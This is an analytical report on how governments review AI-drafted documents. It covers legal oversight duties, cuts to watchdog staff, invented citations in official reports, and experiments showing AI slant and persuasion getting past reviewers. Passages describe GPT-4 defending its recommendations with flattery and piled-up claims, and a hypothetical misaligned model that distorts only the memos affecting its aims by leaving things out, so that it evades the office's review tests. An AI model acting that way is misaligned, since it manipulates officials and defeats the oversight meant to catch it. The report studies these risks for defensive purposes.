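In the United States, the main legal duty concerns the agency's reasoning. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules, requires courts to set aside actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars because the agency hadn't adequately explained the repeal. Agencies must examine the data, answer significant comments and justify their decision whether they are writing a rule or deleting one.

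Ascher and Lewis argue that these duties imply substantive human involvement. Agencies that rely on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and know the models' limits. By analogy, an agency that relied on a language model would have to explain how it chose the model, prompted it and validated the results. They also cite the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which has said an agency may breach its duty to consider public comments if its decision-makers depend on "severely skewed staff summaries". A model's summary of 100,000 comments could be skewed too. DOGE's figures worked out to about a hundredth of a second of human review per comment.

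That rule is narrower than it may sound. The court qualified it with "severely" and "may", and Ascher and Lewis admit that the rule's limits are far from clear. A decision-maker can rely on an ordinary summary without reading the comments, and a challenger would have to show that the summary was badly distorted. The comments are usually public, so she could analyse them herself, but she would also need the summary, which the agency may treat as an internal document.

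Courts are reluctant to ask how carefully an official read something. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that judges should not normally probe the thinking of the official who made a decision, and courts generally presume that officials did their work properly. A well-written AI draft that nobody examined could therefore survive a legal challenge if its published reasons held up. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and note that complete rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

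In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for how agencies use AI in memorandum M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing it before use, training its operators, and having people oversee it who are able to intervene. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the practices.

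Whether a drafting tool counts as high-impact depends on how officials use it. If staff accept nearly all of its recommendations, its output looks like a principal basis for the rule. But the agency can reply that staff make every decision and the tool only advises them, in which case the requirement for human oversight may not apply. The agency would then not have to show that its review works, because it had promised that staff would review the output. This is close to Green's complaint.

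Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

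Even then, Article 14 will mostly protect people in situations like that of the Polish jobseekers, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits and services but not drafting policy memos. European data protection law has a similar limit. Under regulators' guidance on that law, a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement, but the rule covers only decisions about individuals.

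### Who is left to enforce it

A court can act only if somebody sues, but government watchdogs can ask for the spreadsheets without a lawsuit. Each large US department has an inspector general, whose staff audit its programmes and investigate misconduct, and Congress has its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Inspectors general have lost staff along with the departments they oversee. By the end of May 2026, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. HUD's office lost 25 percent of its staff, and its investigative reports fell by 59 percent, the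 largest drop of any department.

A 43-day government shutdown fell within those six months and may explain some of the decline in reports. The counts also treat a short report on one facility the same as a review of a whole department. But the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury, Education and HUD, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. The Partnership argues that investigations decline first because they are mostly discretionary. Offices can probably also put off examining how carefully officials reviewed a tool's recommendations.

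FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would remove 85 posts from the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security. The cut would affect the office's capacity for oversight, according to the budget documents. Oversight also depends on independence, and President Trump fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet inspectors general in his first year back in office. The offices at the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency are among those without a Senate-confirmed head, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*.

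*Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO report published in October 2026, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of that February. The department reported 378 uses of AI at the time. The division doesn't approve each use, so that figure gives an idea of the scale of the department's AI use, not the division's caseload. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The council meant to share solutions between military services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, although the department agreed with the recommendation to address its staffing needs.

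Even watchdogs with enough staff need access to an agency's documents and employees. The GAO examined the federal personnel office after it had lost 35 percent of its employees and proposed using more AI to help make up for them. The office commented on a draft but declined to provide documents, answer written questions or meet the auditors. MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* reports that this prevented the GAO from fully assessing the office's reorganisation. FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees* reports that the Education Department cancelled its inspector general's interviews with staff and insisted on having lawyers present, which it called a necessary safeguard during litigation.

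The GAO plans to monitor the government's use of AI and hire AI experts under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Those experts could learn a lot from the completed HUD spreadsheets, if HUD kept them and agreed to share them.

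## Which errors have passed official review so far?

A watchdog needs an agency's cooperation to examine how agency staff used an AI tool, but anyone can check the footnotes in a published report. Since May 2025, journalists, academics and opposing lawyers have exposed citation errors in official documents from four countries and a European Union agency. In most of these cases, the document cited a study that doesn't exist.

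### A health report with missing studies

On 22 May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on children's health. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. led the commission, which was made up of US Cabinet officials and government scientists. President Trump had given it 100 days to write the report. Kennedy called the science behind the report "gold-standard".

A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the MAHA report's 522 sources did not seem to exist. One was a study of adolescent anxiety, with the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes listed as first author. She told NOTUS that she hadn't written it, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*.

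The Washington Post also reviewed the references and found at least 37 footnotes that appeared more than once and at least 21 dead links, according to its article in The Spokesman-Review, *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. Some links contained "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's software, so someone had collected at least part of the research with AI.

To support the idea that American children take too much medicine, the commission cited an article on asthma steroids that did not exist. The supposed first author, the lung specialist Harold Farber, had published a similar article in 2017 with different colleagues, and it replaced the invented one within hours. The real article still doesn't support a national claim, because its data came from a single Medicaid plan (public insurance for people on low incomes) in Texas between 2011 and 2015. Farber called it "a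 tremendous leap of faith" to apply them to the whole country in 2025, according to Fortune's *RFK Jr.'s 'MAHA report' revealed to have cited studies that don't exist* (2025).

The White House described the problems as "formatting issues", PolitiFact reports, though the updated version replaced sources and reworded some findings.

Checking the footnotes before publication would not have been a large job. NOTUS reporters spent five days on the report's 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*. If two people worked eight-hour days, that comes to about nine minutes per citation.

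### Seven citations and a court order

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled funding for more than 50 programmes that teach young people how to prevent pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections. It also published notices inviting applications under new conditions, which would require grantees to teach abstinence only, along with "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works.

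Two counties and two sexual health organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that represents some of the plaintiffs, reported the results in a court brief. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more had real authors who had each published something with a similar title elsewhere, but the cited articles had never appeared in the journals named. The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two.

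The brief also describes the real articles that HHS may have meant. One, which HHS cited on "adolescent sexual decision-making", was about infection rates among adults with several partners. HHS cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but it compared methods of family planning. The lawyers inferred that someone had probably used AI to draft the notices.

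HHS did not defend the citations, according to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026). The department argued that a full discussion of the merits was impossible in an emergency proceeding. On 19 August, federal judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes him as writing that the notices "(remarkably)" referred to studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

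This is the clearest case of a court holding bad references against an agency, but Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI. His order lasts only until a final ruling (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He also objected that the department had given no explanation or evidence for requiring every programme to teach only abstinence, so he might have blocked the policy even if its footnotes on body literacy had been accurate. The order did not restore the cancelled grants, because the Court of Federal Claims probably has to decide on those (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*).

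The invented articles were on a point where HHS badly needed evidence. By law, three-quarters of the programme's money goes to copying approaches that rigorous studies have already shown to work. Yet HHS had written of a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide. Crosscheck's unsigned analysis *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the footnotes stood in for research the department needed but that did not exist. If that is right, deleting the false references would not have fixed the notices. A reviewer who found one should have asked whether there was any evidence for the claim.

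### Four more cases

| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, US, 2025 | 7 of 522 sources apparently invented | Reporters | White House replaced sources and reworded some findings |
| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect | Outside researchers | Agency corrected some links |
| Deloitte's review of a welfare IT system, Australia, 2025 | Invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment | A university academic | Partial refund and a corrected report |
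| Police intelligence on football fans, England, 2025 | A match that never took place | MPs and journalists | Chief constable retired |
| Draft national AI policy, South Africa, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 academic references invented | Journalists | Government withdrew the draft |
| Teen pregnancy notices, US, 2026 | 2 of 7 articles invented, 3 in the wrong journal | An opposing lawyer | Court blocked the policy for now |

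The figures for ENISA and South Africa come from George (2026), *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. The counts don't all measure the same thing, since an incorrect footnote at ENISA could be a broken link to a real page. In both cases, the issuing body was responsible for checking the document. South Africa's mistake was easier to undo because the policy was still a draft.

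Australia's federal employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients, then accepted and published a report containing invented references and a false quotation. Deloitte and the department both had a chance to catch these errors before Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney noticed them. Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o only in the corrected version. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

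In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, relying partly on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The police had referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. The chief constable at first denied that AI was involved, but later told MPs that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired in January 2026, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

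The consequences were most serious where a judge or a parliamentary committee could demand an answer. HHS had to answer to a judge and the chief constable to a committee, whereas the White House and ENISA could just replace the faulty references. Individual government lawyers also risk serious consequences, because the opposing side reads their work. The US Justice Department's ethics office found that a department lawyer had used AI to draft a court filing with invented quotations and had then misled the court, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg Law report. Bloomberg Law linked the finding to a lawyer in North Carolina who had lost his job in March.

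### Did staff cuts cause them?

The teen pregnancy notices are the most likely example. NOTUS reported that the office that runs the programme appeared to lose all but one of its roughly 50 staff in October 2025, during the government shutdown. Jessica Marcella, who oversaw the office under President Biden, said one person could not do everything a 50-person office had done.

But that November, seven months before the notices came out, the department told all 954 employees it had laid off during the shutdown to return to work, according to KFF Health News' *All HHS Workers Laid Off During Shutdown Have Been Brought Back*. The announcement didn't name the office, and some of its staff may have found other jobs or left in earlier cuts, so the office may still have been short-staffed in June. This possible shortage is a reason to suspect the cuts, but nobody has shown who wrote or cleared the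 notices.

Lack of time is a weak explanation, because checking the seven citations at nine minutes each would have taken about an hour. Lack of knowledge is a better one, since someone who had worked on the programme for years might have recognised at once that the research on body literacy was thin. It is also possible that experienced staff were there but had no say.

The health department had also cut staff in the months before the MAHA report. Anand Parekh, of the Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington, raised understaffing only as a question, asking "Did they not have enough staff?" and "What are the checks?" The 100-day limit explains the errors at least as well, and a commission of Cabinet secretaries could surely have found two people to check the report for a week.

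The other cases point to causes other than staff cuts. Deloitte was an outside contractor paid a substantial fee, and the department relied on it without catching the errors. George blames the ENISA and South African errors on patchy rules that rely on voluntary disclosure and goodwill, not on staff cuts. England's police inspectorate concluded that West Midlands Police had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted. HHS may have done something similar, given how little evidence it offered for its policy.

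Nobody has shown that staff cuts were a cause in any of the six cases. In each case, either nobody opened the sources or nobody acted on what they found, which can also happen in a fully staffed office. The patent examiners' record suggests that reviewers with less time look things up less often, so cuts probably make such failures more likely, though these cases can't confirm it.

### What officials got wrong before AI

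In February 2003, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons programme that included long passages copied without credit from a postgraduate student's article. A Cambridge academic recognised the text. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report rather than peer-reviewed research. Reviewers questioned it, but it remained in the report through several rounds of expert and government review. The panel withdrew it in 2010.

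In both cases people had misused a real source, as they had with Farber's article and the study of infections among adults. Invented references used to be rare because a person had to make up the title, the authors and the journal, and risked their career by doing so. A model does this with no effort or career risk, and without anyone intending it, so an honest official can now publish an invented reference.

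A real reference can also lead to fake research. According to George, publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, largely because of paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts. A reviewer who finds such a paper in a genuine journal will conclude the citation is sound.

These examples do not show whether official documents contain more errors than before. Finding out would require a random sample of old and new documents that the same people checked in the same way.

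### The errors nobody has found

Most known cases involve invented references because outsiders can look references up. To find a faulty inference, they would need the data and some knowledge of the subject. The HUD employee who caught the department's tool misreading the law presumably had to know the law. An accurate but slanted draft may contain no false statement for an outsider to find.

Suppose officials publish 1,000 AI-drafted documents, of which 30 contain an invented reference and 60 contain a serious reasoning error. Outsiders examine a random 100, which would include about three with an invented reference and six with a reasoning error. If they spot every invented reference but only one in six reasoning errors, newspapers will report three invented references and one reasoning error. Readers would conclude that invented references are three times as common as reasoning errors,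 when they are half as common.

Outsiders don't pick documents at random, either. They examined a report by a controversial health secretary, a policy that cost the plaintiffs their grants, and a ban on Israeli football fans. A routine report on freight statistics gets no such scrutiny. It might contain fewer errors, because no one is stretching the evidence to support a cause, or more, because nobody expects anyone to read it.

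The six failures listed here don't show that review usually fails. Nobody knows how many official documents began as AI drafts, so the six could be most of those that outsiders examined or a tiny fraction. The list also leaves out the errors that officials caught, since an invented study that a reviewer deletes never reaches a newspaper.

The cases are more informative about the particular documents. An invented reference tests reviewers much as a deliberately planted error would. It is among the easiest mistakes to find, so if one reached publication, the reviewers probably didn't open the sources around it either. In both US cases, people who began with missing articles then found real ones that didn't support the claims. A journalist or auditor who finds one fake reference therefore has good reason to check the reasoning in the rest of the document.

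### How often models still invent sources

The published error rates are high, but they are for older models. George summarises two studies that asked models to write literature reviews or supply citations. In the first, from 2023, GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. Even when the cited paper existed, GPT-3.5 made a substantive error in the citation 43 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 24 percent of the time. In total, about three-quarters of GPT-3.5's citations and 38 percent of GPT-4's were faulty.

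In the 2025 study, GPT-4o invented about one citation in five, and nearly two-thirds were invented or inaccurate. The results don't show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4, because the studies covered different subjects and defined errors differently. GPT-4o invented more citations on specialised topics than on familiar ones. This is a problem for government, where a memo may depend on a few obscure studies that few staff know.

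These figures don't cover 2026 models that search the web while they write. They should invent far fewer sources, because they can link to pages they have just retrieved. George calls this the design choice "most associated with lower fabrication". The MAHA report loosely fits that pattern. At GPT-4o's rate, about 104 of the report's 522 sources would have been invented, and reporters found seven. But people may have supplied most of the references, or deleted many bad ones before publication.

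Search does less to prevent misdescription. A model can retrieve Farber's article, link to it correctly, and still describe one Texas insurance plan as if it represented the whole country. The older studies don't show how often current models do this in policy work, which is what an agency most needs to know. An agency could estimate the rate for its own tool by sampling 100 citations from recent drafts and having someone check each source against the sentence that cites it. If 10 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 5 and 18 percent, which is precise enough to decide whether to check every citation or only the important ones.

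### What software can catch

Automatic checks could have flagged most of the errors that made the news. Simple programs can find dead links, repeated footnotes and stray "oaicite" markers. A program that compares each title, author and journal with a library database would have flagged five of the seven articles in the teen pregnancy notices. Academic publishers already screen references and manuscripts on a large scale through shared systems such as the STM Integrity Hub. George argues that governments should require similar audits before they publish research.

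These checks also produce false alarms, because library databases cover journal articles better than the government reports, court filings and old engineering manuals that make up much of what a memo cites. Someone would still have to look up each unmatched reference, although checking 20 is far less work than checking 522.

Software is also beginning to check content. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort, uses AI to look for calculation and factual mistakes in published research. A similar tool could compare each claim in a memo with its cited source, and might well flag a study of adults cited to support a claim about adolescents. George calls programs that try to detect AI-written text imperfect. They are also less useful to a reviewer, who needs to know whether a claim is true, whoever wrote it.

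Agencies should run the database checks, which take little effort and would have prevented embarrassment. But the checks would also remove the citation errors that led outsiders to these documents. If HHS had corrected the three journal names and dropped the two invented articles, Talmor would have found five real references, and would have had to read the articles to discover that at least two didn't support the claims. As more agencies adopt the checks, reports of fake citations should become rarer, even if officials read the drafts no more carefully than before.

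## Can a reviewer catch slant and omission as well as false statements?

Even after an agency uses software to remove every invented reference from a draft memo, the memo can lead the agency's head to the wrong decision. The person or model drafting it chooses which options to list, which to put first, what to compare them with and what evidence to leave out. A reviewer can't fact-check these choices, because they aren't statements.

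### Two true memos about brakes

Suppose the law requires truck owners to have their brakes inspected once a year, and an agency head asks whether to make it once a month. The agency's file contains these invented figures:

| Inspection | Crashes involving brake failure, per year | Extra cost to hauliers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual (the present rule) | 400 | none |
| Quarterly | 300 | $60 million |
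| Monthly | 280 | $220 million |

The file also gives the annual number of truck crashes of all kinds, 100,000, and the industry's revenue, $900 billion. Two analysts each write a memo from it.

> Memo A: Brake failure contributes to 400 truck crashes a year. Monthly inspection would prevent 120 of them, a cut of 30 percent, and would cost hauliers about 2 cents of every $100 they earn. We can (1) require monthly inspection or (2) keep the present rule. We recommend option 1.

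> Memo B: Brake failure plays no part in 99.6 percent of truck crashes. Monthly inspection would cost hauliers an extra $220 million a year and would prevent about one truck crash in 830. We can (1) keep the present rule or (2) require monthly inspection. We recommend option 1.

A reviewer who checks each sentence can trace every number in both memos to the file and finds nothing wrong with either, although their recommendations are opposite.

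Memo A compares the 120 crashes with the 400 that involve brakes, which makes the benefit look large, and compares the cost with the whole industry's revenue, which makes the cost look trivial. Memo B compares the same 120 crashes with all 100,000 and gives the cost in dollars. Each memo opens with the number that favors the option it supports and lists that option first. Neither memo mentions quarterly inspection.

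A second reviewer spends 15 minutes on an outline before she opens the memo. She lists the options she expects, including one between annual and monthly, and notes that she needs the cost and the crashes prevented for each, in the same units. When she reads Memo A, she sees that the middle option and the dollar cost are missing and asks for them.

Quarterly inspection prevents 100 crashes for $60 million, or $600,000 each. Going from quarterly to monthly prevents another 20 for $160 million, or $8 million each. The agency head might still choose monthly inspection if those 20 crashes would kill many people, but she would know how much more it costs to prevent them. Comparing the two memos would not have shown her this, because both leave out quarterly inspection.

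An outline is limited by what its writer knows. Anyone might think of quarterly inspection, but probably only an engineer would think of a device that warns drivers when their brakes overheat.

A model could easily write either memo, depending on the prompt. An official who types "draft a memo on why we should require monthly brake inspection" will probably get Memo A. Models also persuade without being asked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that they did so mostly through logic and evidence, which readers also expect in a memo.

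### Opposite findings that passed review

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how well reviewers notice slant in statistical work. They gave AI agents, models that can write and run their own code, four disputed research questions and a dataset for each. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. They then gave every agent the same direction to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result.

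Every agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. On all four questions, agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different results, often in opposite directions. The gap shrank but persisted when the researchers scrambled the immigration data so that there was no relationship to find.

The researchers then asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields to look for serious errors in 40 of the 160 reports. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had done the work or what belief it had started from. For 31 of the 40 reports, at least two of the three reviewers found no serious error. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of all the reports, with similar rates for the two sides.

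The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so 31 of 40 is a rough figure. Most of the reported analyses were defensible, so the reviewers hadn't failed. The slant came both from which analyses the agent tried and from which of the 100 it reported, and the reviewers saw a summary of only the reported one.

The agents' logs show that those with opposite beliefs got almost identical results in the first round of modelling and drifted apart as they decided what to try next. Two of them found much the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare, and responded in different ways, either of which a good statistician might choose. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated the link as a finding, while the other put it down to differences between countries and added adjustments.

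Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 similar analyses and found a weaker effect of belief. Telling the model that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, but encouraging it to search for support had a large one. Among analyses that passed an audit, the share supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest encouragement than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. Miao's agents may have responded more to belief because they had 100 results to choose from, though the two studies also used different models.

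The auditor in Bertran's study was also an AI, but it read the full record of each analysis, including the code. It rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23 percent of those with neutral instructions. A reviewer who can see how an analysis was done therefore has a better chance of catching slant than one who sees only the result. The Department of Transportation deletes unfiled prompts and outputs after seven days, so its reviewers would often not have the full record.

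### When the draft changes the reviewer's own view

A reviewer can compare a draft with her own opinion only if the draft hasn't already changed that opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue one side.

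In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The effect was small, about 0.2 in each direction. Only 30 percent of people whose views the assistant contradicted found its suggestions unbalanced, and only 10 percent of those who agreed with it did. This is worrying when an official prompts a model to support a policy she already likes.

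*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text.

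In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote. They warned some of them beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A notice on an agency's drafting tool that the output may be slanted is therefore unlikely to help much.

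*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used a task closer to government work, asking people to divide a public budget after talking to a model. People who used a biased model moved their allocations towards its position, even when that position opposed their own politics. Those who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

The participants were members of the public, many of whom had no firm view on the subjects they wrote or talked about, and the writing-assistant experiments measured only short-term effects. The views of a transport lawyer with 20 years' experience would probably shift less. In the first of the Williams-Ceci experiments, a third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. The official who prompts the model and edits its text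 is therefore probably more likely to be influenced than the budget officer who reads the finished memo.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reviewer with doubts may go back to the model and challenge it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues analysed 4,339 prompts that 72 BCG consultants sent to GPT-4 while working on a brand case like the one in the consultant experiment. Many questioned GPT-4's suggestion or asked it to justify itself.

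GPT-4 usually defended its original answer, first by adding statistics and analysis that supported the recommendation. If the consultant kept pressing, its replies included an apology, flattery and a promise to be transparent, but still recommended the same brand. After further questions, they combined claims to credibility, more logical argument and friendly "we" language. GPT-4 had produced the extra statistics to support the answer the consultant doubted, although they looked like the result of a second check.

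The size of the study is unclear, because *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have had a correct answer, which would make defending a choice reasonable. A list of GPT-4's tactics also doesn't show how often they changed anyone's mind.

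Newer models may back down more readily, but that wouldn't make their replies a good check, because a model that drops its recommendation whenever someone objects gives the reviewer no more information than one that never does. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat applies in both cases. For Memo A, that means opening the file and finding the quarterly row.

### Persuasion by sheer number of claims

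Newer models can be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. They compared the AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped to pick the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win cash prizes. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

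When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of a minute and a half, it lost its advantage and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across the experiments, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell which conversations contained more false claims.

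An official reading a memo can take her time, open the sources and ask a colleague, which these people could not do. But an AI-drafted memo can easily contain 40 claims that support its recommendation. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, she may be convinced by a one-sided memo in which every claim is true, and checking all 40 would leave her less time to think about what the memo omits.

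Five to ten months later, the AI's original shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points among those who answered again. This fading helps little with a memo, because an agency head may decide within days of reading it.

### A model with aims its users don't share

In all these cases, a person supplied the slant or it arose by accident. Researchers also worry about misaligned models, whose objectives differ from what their developers and users intended. If such a model drafted memos, its errors would no longer be random, which would undermine how an office measures its own review.

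Suppose an office tests its reviewers by planting 10 wrong figures and 10 omissions in a set of drafts. They catch nine of the wrong figures and one of the omissions, so the catch rate is 50 percent. If the model's ordinary mistakes divide evenly between the two kinds, about half will get through. But a model steering the office toward a particular decision would use only omissions, and about nine in ten would get through. The 50 percent rate, though measured correctly, would greatly overstate the office's protection against such a model.

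A model's past performance would mislead reviewers in the same way. Ordinary mistakes occur in both routine and important work, so 50 sound drafts are some evidence that the next one is sound. But a model with an aim of its own would have a reason to distort only the few memos that affected that aim, such as one on how the government should regulate AI companies. The office would need to check those memos as if it had no record of the model.

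How likely this is remains uncertain. Miao and Bertran showed that a model can produce slanted analysis that gets past a reviewer. But the slant came from the researchers' instructions, so their experiments are good evidence that a model can do this but no evidence that it would be motivated to. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them, but the AI in their experiments was following their instructions. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that current models distort memos for their own ends.

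An agency can act before settling the question, because an official with a favourite policy can already get a slanted memo by asking for one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could also decide which positions its models generate arguments for. An outline that shows an option is missing is useful whatever the reason for the omission.

### One model in many agencies

A slant does more harm when many agencies share it. If ten agencies rely on their own analysts, one analyst's preference for inspection rules affects one agency, and an analyst elsewhere who dislikes them may offset it. If all ten use a model that favours inspection rules, the government gets too many of them, and the agencies can't detect the slant by comparing memos.

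Evidence suggests that human advisers slant their analysis too. Miao's immigration question came from an earlier study in which 42 teams of researchers analysed the same survey data. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The gap between AI agents with opposite beliefs was 72 percent as large as the gap between these teams. But the agents differed far more than the people in how statistically certain their results looked, which could make a slanted estimate harder for an official to resist.

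Human slant is easier to manage because officials often know about it and it varies between offices. The agency head expects the programme office to like its own programme and the budget office to dislike the cost. When the two offices argue during clearance, they bring out facts that one of them would have left out. If both drafted their comments with the same model, they might disagree less and bring out fewer of these facts.

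An agency could instead ask several models. Bertran found that four models with the same instructions sometimes reached quite different conclusions on two of the three datasets, so a second model can reveal that an answer depends on which model does the analysis. But on the third dataset the models reached similar conclusions, and other research has found shared biases. *IssueBench* (2025) used about 2.5 million requests for help with writing on 212 political issues and reports that the models had "strikingly similar biases" on the vast majority of them. Fortune (2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in which various models, when asked for workplace advice, favoured the fashionable answer over the one that best suited the situation. A reviewer can therefore use disagreement between models to decide what to check, but agreement between them should reassure her much less than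 agreement between two independent experts.

For statistical claims, Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with those of many reasonable analyses of the same data, run by AI agents. The m-value is the share of those analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one. If only 2 of 100 analyses found that monthly inspection cut brake crashes by 30 percent or more, the m-value would be 0.02, and a reviewer should ask why the memo used that figure. When they applied the method to the immigration study done by human teams, 13.5 percent of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the AI agents' results.

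This is affordable, since each agent in their main experiment cost about $1.68 and took a quarter of an hour. But it tests only a number that the memo contains. If the memo left out quarterly inspection, the agents would analyse monthly inspection in 100 ways without anyone finding out that quarterly inspection would do nearly as well.

Members of the public might notice such an omission in a proposed rule. Hauliers who saw only annual and monthly inspection in the published text would have good reason to suggest quarterly inspection in their comments, and the agency would have to respond. An internal memo has no public comment period, so the agency head may choose monthly inspection before anyone outside the agency learns that quarterly inspection was an option.

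## Which review methods help a small staff catch more?

The reviewer who noticed that quarterly inspection was missing from Memo A had spent 15 minutes writing an outline before she opened it. An office with few reviewers has to decide which drafts deserve that time, and whether another method would find more in the same 15 minutes. Of the seven realistic methods, researchers have tested some in experiments, and auditors and airports have used others for decades. Most of the experiments involved diagnoses, quiz questions or short writing tasks, so how far their results apply to AI-drafted memos is partly a matter of judgement.

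### Answer first, then read

In the commit-first method, a reviewer reads the question and the main evidence, then writes her own answer or an outline of a good memo before opening the draft. She looks into every difference between her version and the draft. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

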